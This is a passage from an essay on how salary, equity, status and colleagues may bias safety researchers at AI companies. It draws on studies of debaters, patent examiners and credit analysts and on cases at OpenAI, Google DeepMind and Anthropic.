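People inside AI companies also report that money has little influence on them. In an online discussion, a reader asked a new Anthropic employee why he felt comfortable accepting equity when he might have to conclude that it was unsafe to release a model or keep training it. Another employee with equity replied that he didn't think it affected his decisions much, and that he thought the good he could do by directing the money to worthwhile causes justified the risk.

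He gave several reasons. When he argues inside the company for measures that would cost it money, he doesn't notice his equity influencing him, and he isn't sure he has ever thought about it at those times. He found it easy to pledge half of his equity to charity. If the value of his shares influenced his behaviour, he would expect to put much more effort into reducing his taxes. He also considers his social and professional surroundings a far larger source of bias than his equity.

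He accepted that money promised to charity could still bias him, since the charities would receive more if Anthropic did well. But his colleagues hold far more equity than he does, and he expects much of it to go to similar causes. So even if he owned no shares, he would have almost as strong a charitable reason to want the company to succeed.

Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not consciously thinking about money is poor evidence that it doesn't influence them. The employee agreed that this was a risk and that outsiders could reasonably take it seriously. He said many things biased him, such as having a stable, high-status job and not wanting to hurt people's feelings. But he remained quite sure that his equity contributed only a tiny part of his bias, and he accepted that readers were entitled not to believe him.

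The blind spot makes what he notices while arguing unreliable as evidence. His other reasons are somewhat better because they concern things he did. But motivated reasoning, unlike tax planning, takes no deliberate effort, so someone who neglects tax planning could still be prone to it. His arguments for costly measures count in his favour, though a bias might show up mainly in the measures he never thought to propose.

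### How much should the statement count?

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a sincere denial is such weak evidence. Suppose that pay biases half of the safety researchers at AI companies and doesn't affect the rest. Suppose also that 95% of the unaffected researchers say pay doesn't influence them, and that 80% of the biased ones say the same, because most of them haven't noticed the bias.

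If 95 of 100 unaffected researchers and 80 of 100 affected researchers would say they don't care about the money, someone who hears this should raise their estimate of the chance that the speaker is unaffected from 50% to 95 in 175, or about 54%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence favours one possibility over another, is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.19, where a ratio of 1 would mean the statement provides no evidence either way.

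The strength of this evidence depends on how often affected people notice the influence. If only 40% of them denied it, the statement would raise the chance that the speaker is unaffected from 50% to about 70%. The true rate could well be higher. In Pronin and colleagues' study of character ratings, 76% of the students who rated themselves better than average denied that they had been too generous, though some of them were right and the study tested a different bias. Using 76% instead of 80% raises the chance only to about 56%.

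Admissions are much more informative than denials. In the original example, 5 unaffected researchers and 20 affected ones would say that pay influences them, so a person who says it has an 80% chance of being affected. That doesn't make her a worse choice for a sensitive job than a colleague who denies it, since she has noticed the problem and can do something about it. If an employer punished such admissions, researchers would soon stop making them.

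### What would be better evidence?

Giving up money is more convincing evidence than a statement that costs nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of unaffected researchers would give up a large block of unvested shares over a safety dispute, compared with 4% of affected ones. Seeing a researcher do this would raise the chance that she is unaffected from 50% to 83%. Seeing that she hasn't would lower it only to about 45%, or less far if she has never had a reason to do it. The sacrifice is weaker evidence if she is already rich, because she may not find it difficult, or if she may have had other motives, such as a better offer elsewhere or her friends' admiration.

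Statements against interest are also useful. American courts sometimes accept second-hand evidence of a statement that damaged the person who made it, on the theory that people rarely say such things unless they believe them. A safety researcher makes such a statement when she tells her managers that a profitable model should not be released yet. One participant in the discussion about equity thought that her colleagues might find her more persuasive if she owned stock, because she too would bear the loss she was asking them to accept.

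The same participant doubted this would work with the public, because people struggle to tell what is in a company's interest. Many people believe AI companies talk about human extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, so a general warning about AI does little to show that an employee is independent. A specific claim that her employer's next model failed a safety test is better evidence, since it is much harder to mistake for advertising.

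Predictions help if the researcher records them before she has a stake in the answer. Before she applies, she could write down what she expects the company to do over the next two years and which actions would convince her that joining was a mistake. That would make it harder to decide later that a broken promise had never mattered. She could also forecast what her employer and its competitors will do and compare the errors. If she gave her employer an 80% chance of meeting each of ten safety commitments and it met five, while her forecasts for the competitors were about right, she would have some reason to suspect favouritism. Ten forecasts are too few to prove it, because her employer may have had a bad year.

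### A conflict of interest doesn't make a claim false

A safety researcher who owns shares in her employer may be right that its new model is safe. If she would probably have said so whether or not it was, her statement should change outsiders' views very little, and it gives them no reason to think the model is unsafe. She may also know things her critics don't, since she has worked with the model and they may not have.

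An industry researcher's financial interest matters most when others have to take her word for something, and much less when she publishes her data and methods so that others can check the analysis. Even then, they should still ask which results she left out. Her critics' arguments deserve the same scrutiny, because critics can have interests of their own. A researcher who turned down a large salary may want to believe that the job would have done harm, and a nonprofit that warns about AI companies may find it easier to raise money when people fear those companies.

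## Do equity, status and colleagues pull harder than salary?

Suppose a safety researcher at Anthropic has to report whether a new model is safe enough to release, and suspects it isn't. Four things could pull her towards a more lenient verdict: her salary, her equity, her hopes of promotion and respect inside the company, and the opinions of the colleagues she sees every day.

She earns the same salary whatever she writes, unless the company dismisses her, so salary influences her through the fear of losing her job. How much she fears that depends on her alternatives. Based on the midpoint of each advertised salary range, as before, she would earn about $30,000 a year less at METR and about $285,000 less at the UK AI Security Institute.

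Equity can cost her money even if her job is secure, because a delayed release may lower the share price. If she holds the 6,020 shares from the earlier example, a 5% fall from $83 would cost her about $25,000. If her report has a one in ten chance of causing such a fall, her expected loss is $2,500. An early employee with a hundred times as many shares would face an expected loss of $250,000. Equity also makes dismissal more expensive. After one year she would forfeit $375,000 in unvested shares, so even a 2% chance of dismissal has an expected cost of $7,500. The probabilities are invented, but they suggest that equity mainly makes a newcomer want to keep her job and a rich early employee want the share price to stay high.

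Promotion and respect can influence much smaller decisions, long before anyone decides whether to release a model. A safety researcher's colleagues may have spent months on the model, and her manager chooses who leads the next project. If she wants them to think of her as helpful, she may soften the wording of a finding or skip a test that would annoy people.

A researcher's colleagues can influence her views without offering her any reward. If everyone at lunch considers a 1% chance of some accident acceptable, she may come to agree, and then sincerely report that the model is safe enough. It is hard to tell when this is a bias, because her colleagues may know things that outsiders don't and may be right. Salary, equity and the wish for respect can also lead her to keep quiet without changing her mind.

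### Scholl and Carlsmith on equity

In the equity discussion described earlier, the new Anthropic employee was Joe Carlsmith and the reader who questioned him was Adam Scholl. Carlsmith had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, where he wrote about the dangers of advanced AI. He joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In a long essay announcing the move, he put the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He also wrote that no AI company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

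Scholl thought that anyone taking a job like this should first make sure that an unfavourable evaluation would not cost them a huge sum. He considered this one of the most basic precautions. Ideally, he wrote, people who influence risk assessments at AI companies would also sell their shares in other AI businesses. He accepted that this is difficult when so much of the stock market depends on AI, and thought it less urgent because employees have far more influence over their own company's value than over any other company's.

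Another reader objected that someone whose judgement can be swayed by equity may be wrong for the job. The reply was that the evidence about AI risk is so ambiguous that it will rarely be obvious in a given case that human survival is at stake. Even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are unclear, which is why society generally prefers powerful people not to have extreme conflicts of interest. This fits Kunda's finding that vague questions leave the most room for bias.

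Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He pointed out that equity can bias an employee's beliefs about risk, and can also give an employee who sees the risk clearly a selfish reason to ignore it. He thought the problem was greatest for decisions such as dropping out of the race to build advanced AI, and for leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He also thought refusing equity would help a good deal, though someone who relied on a cash salary could still be afraid to make trouble.

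He accepted the equity anyway, for now, partly because he could give the money away. He guessed that many people who share his charitable aims should be glad that some Anthropic employees had taken equity, depending on how much those employees donate and to what. He also wanted security, the freedom to change careers or pay for his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He said he gave weight to selfish as well as altruistic considerations.

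Carlsmith was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. A company could pay its safety evaluators the same total in cash. But if safety researchers gave up their equity for nothing, capabilities jobs would pay far more, and researchers who care about both safety and money might choose them.

He planned to keep thinking after he started, and to consult colleagues, friends and advisers. He would consider giving up the equity, or a more complicated arrangement, if his view of the pros and cons, his role, his influence or the state of AI changed. This plan is weak because it relies on his own later judgement. By the time he reconsiders, he may own more shares, and many of the colleagues he consults will probably own shares too. He would be better protected if he had named an event that would oblige him to give up the equity.

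Some readers were more concerned about Carlsmith's equity than about other people's. One thought he was likely to hold a position where outsiders would need to see that he had no conflict of interest. The other Anthropic employee in the discussion agreed that Carlsmith might have done better to refuse equity for this reason, but doubted that refusing would have improved his thinking much.

### Do surroundings distort more than equity?

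That employee thought his surroundings biased him far more than his equity did. He guessed that a decision such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco easily has ten times as much effect as equity on how someone approaches these questions. If he is right, a researcher who wants to think clearly should focus on whom she talks to and where she lives.

Another participant had heard a similar argument before and found it plausible that friends and colleagues who all share a belief compromise a person's thinking more than equity does. But she concluded instead that a researcher should refuse the equity and also make an explicit plan for dealing with the influence of friends and colleagues.

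Even if equity biases a researcher less than her colleagues do, it can still change some of her decisions. Suppose she opposes a release whenever she puts the chance of serious harm above 5%. Her colleagues' optimism lowers her estimates by one percentage point, and her equity lowers them by a further 0.1 points. Because of her colleagues, she no longer opposes releases for which her unbiased estimate would have been between 5% and 6%, and her equity extends that range to 6.1%. If her unbiased estimates are spread evenly over this range, equity changes a tenth as many decisions as her colleagues do. That could still matter a lot if one of those decisions concerns a catastrophe. Refusing shares is also much easier than replacing one's friends, so equity might be worth tackling first even if it is the smaller problem.

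The effects of equity and colleagues are hard to separate. At Anthropic, most of the colleagues a researcher hears from every day own shares. If equity makes each of them slightly more optimistic, some of their social influence on her is an indirect effect of their equity. She would still be exposed to their optimism after giving up her own shares.

The employee's ranking also relies largely on introspection, which the bias blind spot makes unreliable. It is less embarrassing to admit being influenced by friends than by money, so people may overstate how much more their friends influence them. But some experimental evidence suggests that social roles can change beliefs without financial incentives.

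### Debaters who persuade themselves

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers announced a motion, such as whether to regret free movement within the European Union, and randomly assigned each team to argue for or against it. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. They answered one survey just before the debate and another straight after it.

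The survey asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement, if true, would help one side, and more accurate answers gave debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize. Before they learned their sides, the two groups held the same beliefs on average. After the 15 minutes, their estimates differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each group leaning towards the statements that suited its case.

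The debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. These estimates had nothing to do with their own speaking skill, yet the two sides differed by 5.9 points. But before the debate, their assigned side made no clear difference to how they divided money between charities.

Listening to the other side's arguments for an hour did little to correct the debaters' biases. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points, but the gap in confidence widened to about 8, even though debaters could list more arguments for the opposing side than before. At the two online competitions, raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no statistically significant effect. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts but just as overconfident in their side. The judges correctly predicted the bias, so the debating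 community has it despite being aware of it.

Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to preparation. Debaters work harder on arguments for their own side and don't fully allow for this when they judge the case. Staff at AI companies do something similar when they prepare to defend a release or answer a critic. Believing their own case may help them, since debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher.

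The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies. Most of the debaters were students, and the researchers measured their beliefs within minutes or hours, so the bias may have faded by the next day. An employee may argue for the same company for years, which could strengthen the bias, but she also has much longer to find out she is wrong. The study is good evidence that having to argue for a side can change beliefs, but it doesn't test the effect of simply working among people who hold a view.

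### People who hope for a company job

These pulls can affect a researcher before any company has hired her. A student or a government evaluator might be less critical of a company's safety claims because she hopes to work for the company. Other professions provide good evidence on this, because many people in them judge firms and later go to work for them.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them. Many examiners leave for law firms that file applications for inventors. The move usually brings a large pay rise, and examiners see the law firm's name on the paperwork. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

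An examiner might join a firm because it submits good applications, which would explain the result without any bias. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at law firms that never hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did. An examiner who wanted to work in that area might have hoped for a job at any of them. Grant rates for these firms were 6.2% to 11% higher. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old university, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. They chose their universities before examining any patents, so their experience of a firm's applications cannot have influenced that choice.

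The favouritism was weaker in years when firms were hiring few examiners, as one would expect if examiners were trying to please possible employers. The patents they granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality. This could happen without a secret deal or even a conscious wish for favour, since an examiner might merely have felt that it would be rude to be difficult.

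Credit analysts, who rate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, show a similar but smaller effect. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but there was no evidence that they inflated other firms' ratings. Tabakovic and Wollmann put this inflation at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

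The hope of a better job can also improve people's work. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings. Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank that sold the securities Moody's rated. Kempf estimates that when the chance of getting such a job rose by one standard deviation, ratings became 38% to 44% more accurate. Analysts presumably worked harder to impress employers.

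But analysts who were generous to a particular bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, though being generous in general did not help. ProMarket's article on an earlier version of the study adds that the quality of analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities fell in their last year at Moody's. Carelessness before leaving can't easily explain this, because their other ratings didn't suffer. The article also describes Ben Lourie's finding that stock analysts become more optimistic about the firm that will hire them and more pessimistic about its rivals.

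These results suggest that someone who hopes to join an AI company will try to do excellent research, and that this hope may improve most of her work. The bias is likely to appear in a few judgements about the company she wants to join or its competitors. There are only a handful of AI companies, so she would know which one to please. An outside researcher who wanted a job at Anthropic, for instance, might be a little too kind to Anthropic's safety plans and a little too harsh about OpenAI's.

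She may also expect a company to reward her for finding flaws. Tabakovic and Wollmann mention research in which law firms that defend companies against the American financial regulator hired its tougher lawyers. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) points out that the effects of such moves vary from one agency to another. An AI company has good reason to hire someone who can break its safeguards, but less reason to hire someone who concludes that it should stop building advanced models.

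### Status and favours

Small favours may influence judgement even when no job is on offer. UT News' *Business Professors Show That One Good Turn Elicits Better Stock Ratings* (2007) describes surveys by Michael Clement and James Westphal in which 63% of Wall Street analysts said company executives had done them favours. After a company reported poor results, analysts who had received at least two favours were half as likely to downgrade it as those who had received none. Executives may have chosen to help analysts who already liked them, so favours might not explain the whole difference. AI companies can also do favours for outside researchers, such as giving them early access to a model or introducing them to company leaders.

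Group loyalty could also have an effect. In *Partisan Professionals*, Kempf and Tsoutsoura matched credit analysts to voter records and compared analysts who rated the same firm in the same quarter. Those outside the president's party downgraded firms more often. They probably had little to gain from this, and may just have been gloomier about the economy than their colleagues.

Inside AI companies, some kinds of work and some opinions bring more respect, promotion and access than others. Capabilities work plausibly has the advantage, since it produces the models that the company sells and the public admires. But the Anthropic employees in the discussion describe the pull of status more as a matter of belonging than as a contest between capabilities and safety. The employee who defended his equity mentioned the comfort of a prestigious job, the appeal of being in the know and the fear of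 saying something wrong. These could make a safety researcher reluctant to criticise a release without making her want to join the team that built it.

Carlsmith thought he was substantially more worried about AI systems escaping human control than the typical person at Anthropic, so drifting towards his colleagues' views would make him less worried. He acknowledged that the company could be something of an echo chamber. But he refused to promise that he would never come to agree with his colleagues more, because he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. That is reasonable, but if he did come to agree with them more, neither he nor anyone else could easily tell whether he had learned something or merely fitted in.

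He also worried that so many safety researchers were joining Anthropic that it might encourage groupthink, distort status within the field and make people less willing to criticise the company. If so, the pull of status would also affect people who have never worked there. A researcher at a nonprofit may have friends at Anthropic, want invitations to its events and expect to apply for a job there in a year or two.

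In a separate online discussion, someone who had chosen to work on biological risks listed several such incentives among people concerned about the long-term future. They said AI companies paid higher salaries than outside organisations, and experimental AI research offered better pay, locations and job security than theoretical work. To help measure the effect, a reader asked how much researchers inside and outside the companies differ in their estimates of the risk of disaster, and how many safety researchers later move to capabilities work. Less worried people may be more likely to join, so it would be better to ask the same people for their estimates before they join and again a few years later.

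### Critics have incentives too

People who criticise AI companies from outside usually own no equity in them, but salary, status and colleagues can still influence their views. A campaigner's salary may depend on a few donors who fund her because they think AI is extremely dangerous. If she decided the danger was small, she would have to tell them that her project deserved less money. A researcher at Anthropic who concludes that a model is unsafe is in much the same position with her managers.

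A critic whose readers follow him for warnings about AI may also lose some of them if he reports that a company has handled a risk well. He may lose standing among his friends, particularly if they regard working for an AI company as shameful. And someone who argues every week that AI companies are reckless is arguing one side, as the debaters did, but he has far more practice and no coin toss to remind him that he could have been on the other side.

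Outsiders can face pressure to soften their criticism as well as pressure to sound alarmed. A critic who hopes to work at an AI company, or wants access to its models, has a reason to be polite. Many outsiders also own shares in AI businesses through a pension or an index fund, although one person's criticism will hardly affect the value of those shares. An evaluator at METR might worry both that she will lose access if her report is harsh and that donors will think her work is unnecessary if it is mild.

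The participant who wanted to address both equity and surroundings accepted that AI pessimists have social biases too. She still thought it fair to hold company employees to a higher standard when their product may have a 10% or greater chance of destroying the world. Employees' decisions also take effect more directly than a biased critic's arguments, which can mislead the public or help bring about a bad law. A biased evaluator can approve a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has tested.

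### Can the four pulls be ranked?

The studies measure very different things, but dividing each effect by the usual spread of the answers gives a rough common scale.

| Study | What could bias people | Size of the effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and colleagues, debaters | Having to argue for a side | 0.23–0.26 |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann, patent examiners | Hope of a job at a firm | 0.18–0.25 |
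| Cornaggia and colleagues, credit analysts | Hope of a job at a firm | About 0.10 |

These figures can't show that one influence is stronger than another. A job at a law firm or a bank brings money, respect and new colleagues together, so the studies of examiners and analysts don't show which of the three motivated them. The results for debaters and examiners are also hard to compare, because the debaters' bias came from 15 minutes of preparation, while the examiners made real decisions over several years. No study here measures how holding shares affects judgements about safety, or how much a person's views shift after a year among optimistic colleagues.

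The best-supported conclusion is that people can be biased without a financial reason. The debaters' beliefs shifted even though they would have earned more by being accurate, and advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment who earned a fixed fee also shifted their beliefs. So it is reasonable to take status and colleagues at least as seriously as money. But the claim that surroundings matter ten times as much as equity is still a guess, and Gneezy and colleagues' experiments on commissions are evidence against dismissing money.

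Which incentive is strongest probably differs from person to person. Salary and the effect of one report on her shares probably matter little to a new safety researcher with a good offer from METR, and I expect respect and her colleagues' opinions to influence her more. Salary may be the strongest influence on someone who supports a family and has no comparable offer. Equity could easily outweigh everything else for an early employee who has tens of millions of dollars in shares and must decide whether the company should stop training its best model.

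## What does the record of the AI companies show?

The studies described so far tested students, auditors, doctors and patent examiners. The evidence about AI company staff comes mostly from events that nobody designed as a test, and money is only one of several possible explanations for what people did.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board headed a nonprofit and was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' returns. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days.

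The employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, but the investors had not yet sent the money. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) judged the deal almost certain to fail without Altman, and *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) also reported that it was in doubt. Altman's return revived the sale. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) put its size at up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. If employees had sold the whole billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. But other investors could sell too, and early employees presumably had far more to sell than recent ones.

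The letter's signers asked for the outcome that would rescue the share sale, which fits the theory that money biased their judgement. Other theories fit about as well. The board had not clearly explained the dismissal, and staff could reasonably have feared that the company would collapse. Even Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped to remove Altman, signed the letter and said he regretted his part. Others may have signed because everyone around them had. Some current and former employees later told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, also described pressure but did not sign, according to *OpenAI #8*, a post in Zvi's newsletter on AI. He agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter's demands didn't include an independent board to replace it.

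The signatures are also a poor guide to what employees believed. One former employee told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) adds that staff disliked the idea of moving there partly because of Microsoft's culture and partly because they might lose money. So some employees were thinking about money. This explains why they didn't want to work for Microsoft, but it doesn't show whether money affected their opinion of Altman. OpenAI's researchers had other options, such as Salesforce, whose head offered to match the cash and equity of any who resigned (Fortune, 2023). But that offer might not have made up for losing the chance to sell shares they already held.

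If money was the main motive, employees with many shares to sell should have been more likely to sign than recent hires with few. The letter can't show whether they were, because 97% of the staff signed and the 23 who didn't are too few to reveal a pattern. It also shows little about safety researchers, who were a small part of the workforce.

Some senior staff may have kept their real opinions to themselves. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports a claim by Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, that executives had sent the board documents to support serious complaints about him. Toner said that some of them later played down what they had told the board. If she is right, these executives hid their concerns once Altman was back in charge, which is self-censorship rather than motivated reasoning. However, Toner has an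 interest in defending her decision to dismiss him.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, which Gizmodo describes as potentially worth millions of dollars. Vox also reported that OpenAI gave some people only seven days to sign.

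Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to give up his freedom to criticise the company when he left in April 2024, even though he expected to lose his equity. He estimated that the equity would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly once it came close to building AGI, but he didn't yet know what he would want to say about the company and wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it.

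Altman apologised for the provision. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat, although Gizmodo reports that his signature was on leaked documents containing such terms. NBC Los Angeles reports that on 23 May the company told former employees it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit documents. Quartz quotes an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, which may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) refers to releasing "a majority" of past employees.

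Kokotajlo therefore seems not to have lost the equity, but he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign. His refusal is much better evidence of independence than a statement that he didn't care about money. But it isn't evidence about the people who signed, some of whom may have had no criticisms to make or may have thought the agreement was routine paperwork.

OpenAI could also influence former employees without cancelling their equity. Its shares had no public market, so they relied on sales arranged by the company to turn their equity into cash. Vox reported that when some departing employees objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI warned that it might exclude them from future sales instead.

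The agreements show that companies can use equity to keep former employees silent, which is different from biasing their judgement. A former employee who kept quiet to protect her shares might have seen the company's faults clearly, but her silence could mislead other people. In 2023, a safety researcher with an offer from OpenAI might have asked ten former employees about the company and heard no serious complaints. She could not have known that some of them could lose most of their savings by answering candidly. Silence may eventually affect beliefs too, because someone who has promised never to criticise a company has a reason to decide that there was nothing important to say.

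### Turner's departure from Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a research scientist who studies alignment, left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon. The American government had been pressing AI companies to supply their models for any lawful use, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, which damaged its business. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he wrote a 25-page counterproposal and sent it to the company's head, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never answered him. Google then signed a contract that reportedly had fewer restrictions than OpenAI's.

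Part of Turner's complaint is that signing the contract with the Pentagon appears to violate a 2018 pledge. Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, all pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that people at Google who had signed the pledge should have explained how staying was consistent with it, said openly that they no longer held to it, or resigned. He is not convinced by the possible reply that a contract can fail to rule out a use without supporting it, because Google gave up its ability to restrict what the Pentagon does with the models. Dean left Google later that summer. Turner welcomed this but knew of no public evidence that Dean left because of the contract.

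There is little evidence here that money kept people in their jobs. Dean was Google's thirtieth employee and is presumably so rich that another year's pay would hardly matter to him. Turner complains that prominent researchers outside the company also stayed publicly silent, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. Russell did not work for Google, so a Google salary does not explain his silence. Turner suspects that people were partly afraid of the Trump administration. The signers who stayed may also have believed they could do more good from inside. Turner thinks this belief failed its clearest test, since employees who objected on ethical grounds won no binding concessions. But he wasn't at the negotiations, and he accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

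More than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to reject classified contracts, but Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal. An employee who resigns gives up her pay, unvested shares, colleagues and whatever influence she has, while signing a letter requires little sacrifice. Many of the signers may also have thought the contract was wrong but not bad enough to resign over.

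The dispute concerned how a government would use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about whether staff misjudge the danger of the systems themselves. It does show that a sincere promise can fail when keeping it becomes expensive. The 2018 pledge apparently set no penalty for breaking it, and nobody had the job of deciding whether a signer had done so.

### Coxon's departure from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He told Axios that he had been at the company for four months, about two months short of the six that employees must stay before any stock vests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

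Coxon is a less straightforward example than the headlines suggest. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and was not a safety researcher. He still owned OpenAI equity and therefore had a financial interest in the industry. In principle, he could gain if customers left Anthropic for OpenAI, although he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

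His resignation is good evidence that he believed what he said, because he gave up something valuable to say it. It isn't evidence that Anthropic had behaved badly, and it can't show that unvested equity keeps other people from leaving. Mills does point out, though, that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. If equity delays resignations, departures should cluster just after vesting dates. A company could check this in its own records, but there are too few public resignations to test it from outside. Some people would also wait for a vesting date before leaving even if they had no complaint about safety.

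### Employees who stay and warn

Several people who still work at AI companies think AI is dangerous. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest theory of how these companies bias their staff, which is that employees come to think AI is safe because their income depends on it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and wrote, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

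Hubinger's remark about his own employer went against his own interest, and he made it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It shows that a researcher can hold a senior job at an AI company and still think the technology is extremely dangerous. Marks's claim is weaker evidence because it is one manager's impression. If it is true, it counts against the idea that people worry less as they gain pay and rank. But the senior staff may already have been the most worried when they joined.

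However, bias need not affect a person's overall estimate of the danger. Anthropic has always presented itself as the company that takes the danger seriously, so an employee who gives a high estimate probably loses little respect there. An employee would find it more awkward to ask whether Anthropic makes the danger smaller or larger. Coxon wrote that staff understand the risks but believe no rival would act as responsibly, so they feel they have to build the technology first. Someone who believes this can fear the technology and keep building it with a clear conscience.

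Suppose an Anthropic employee thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% with the company in the race and would be 12% without it. She concludes that Anthropic lowers the risk by two percentage points. But if she is too harsh on its rivals, and an unbiased estimate for a world without Anthropic would be 9.5%, then the company raises the risk by half a point, perhaps by speeding up the race. Whether or not she is biased, she would tell the public that the risk is 10% and sound equally worried.

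Coxon thought this kind of error was happening. He told Axios that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps justify pushing ahead. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was better placed than most people to compare them, but four months is a short time to judge a company. The rivals may also deserve the suspicion.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at several AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan reports that they asked for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. So many signatures are strong evidence that working for an AI company doesn't stop people from publicly supporting limits on the industry.

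The letter is weaker evidence that employees would accept a personal loss. A slowdown by every company would harm an employer's competitive position, and so its share price, less than a pause by that employer alone. Asking for tools that might be used one day is also easier than asking for a halt this month. And the signers were a minority, since they came from several companies but their number was equal to only about a quarter of Anthropic's workforce.

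By contrast, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter, whose demand matched their financial interests. But money can't be the only explanation for the difference. The 2023 letter came from staff at one small company in a crisis who wanted their chief executive back, while the 2026 letter was a call for a policy, open to staff at several large companies.

### How do employees compare with other researchers?

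Individual cases can't show what is typical, because people who resign in public or contradict their employer get far more attention than people who quietly carry on. Evidence about whole groups would be better. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts ran a well-known survey of machine learning researchers. According to Nolan, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

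Hubinger's estimate is above the first figure and close to the second, even though it covers only ten years, so he may well be more worried than the typical machine learning researcher. But people who choose to work on safety are usually more worried to begin with, so a test for bias should compare him with safety researchers at universities and nonprofits. Other surveys may separate researchers by employer, and there may be studies of which safety topics company researchers publish on and how many staff move from safety to capabilities work, but this section does not examine them.

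Such data would need careful interpretation. If company researchers published little on whether AI development should slow down, they might be avoiding a topic that threatens their pay, they might have written papers that the company didn't approve for publication, or they might have chosen work that requires the newest models and left policy to people who don't need them. A safety researcher who moves to a capabilities team may have changed her mind about the danger, or may never have been very worried. The number of such moves would also have to be compared with the number of people who move in the other direction, and with how many safety researchers outside the companies take capabilities jobs.

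### Who joins, what the job does and what insiders know

If a survey found that safety researchers at AI companies put the chance of a catastrophe at 9% on average, while those elsewhere put it at 18%, the difference would have at least three possible explanations.

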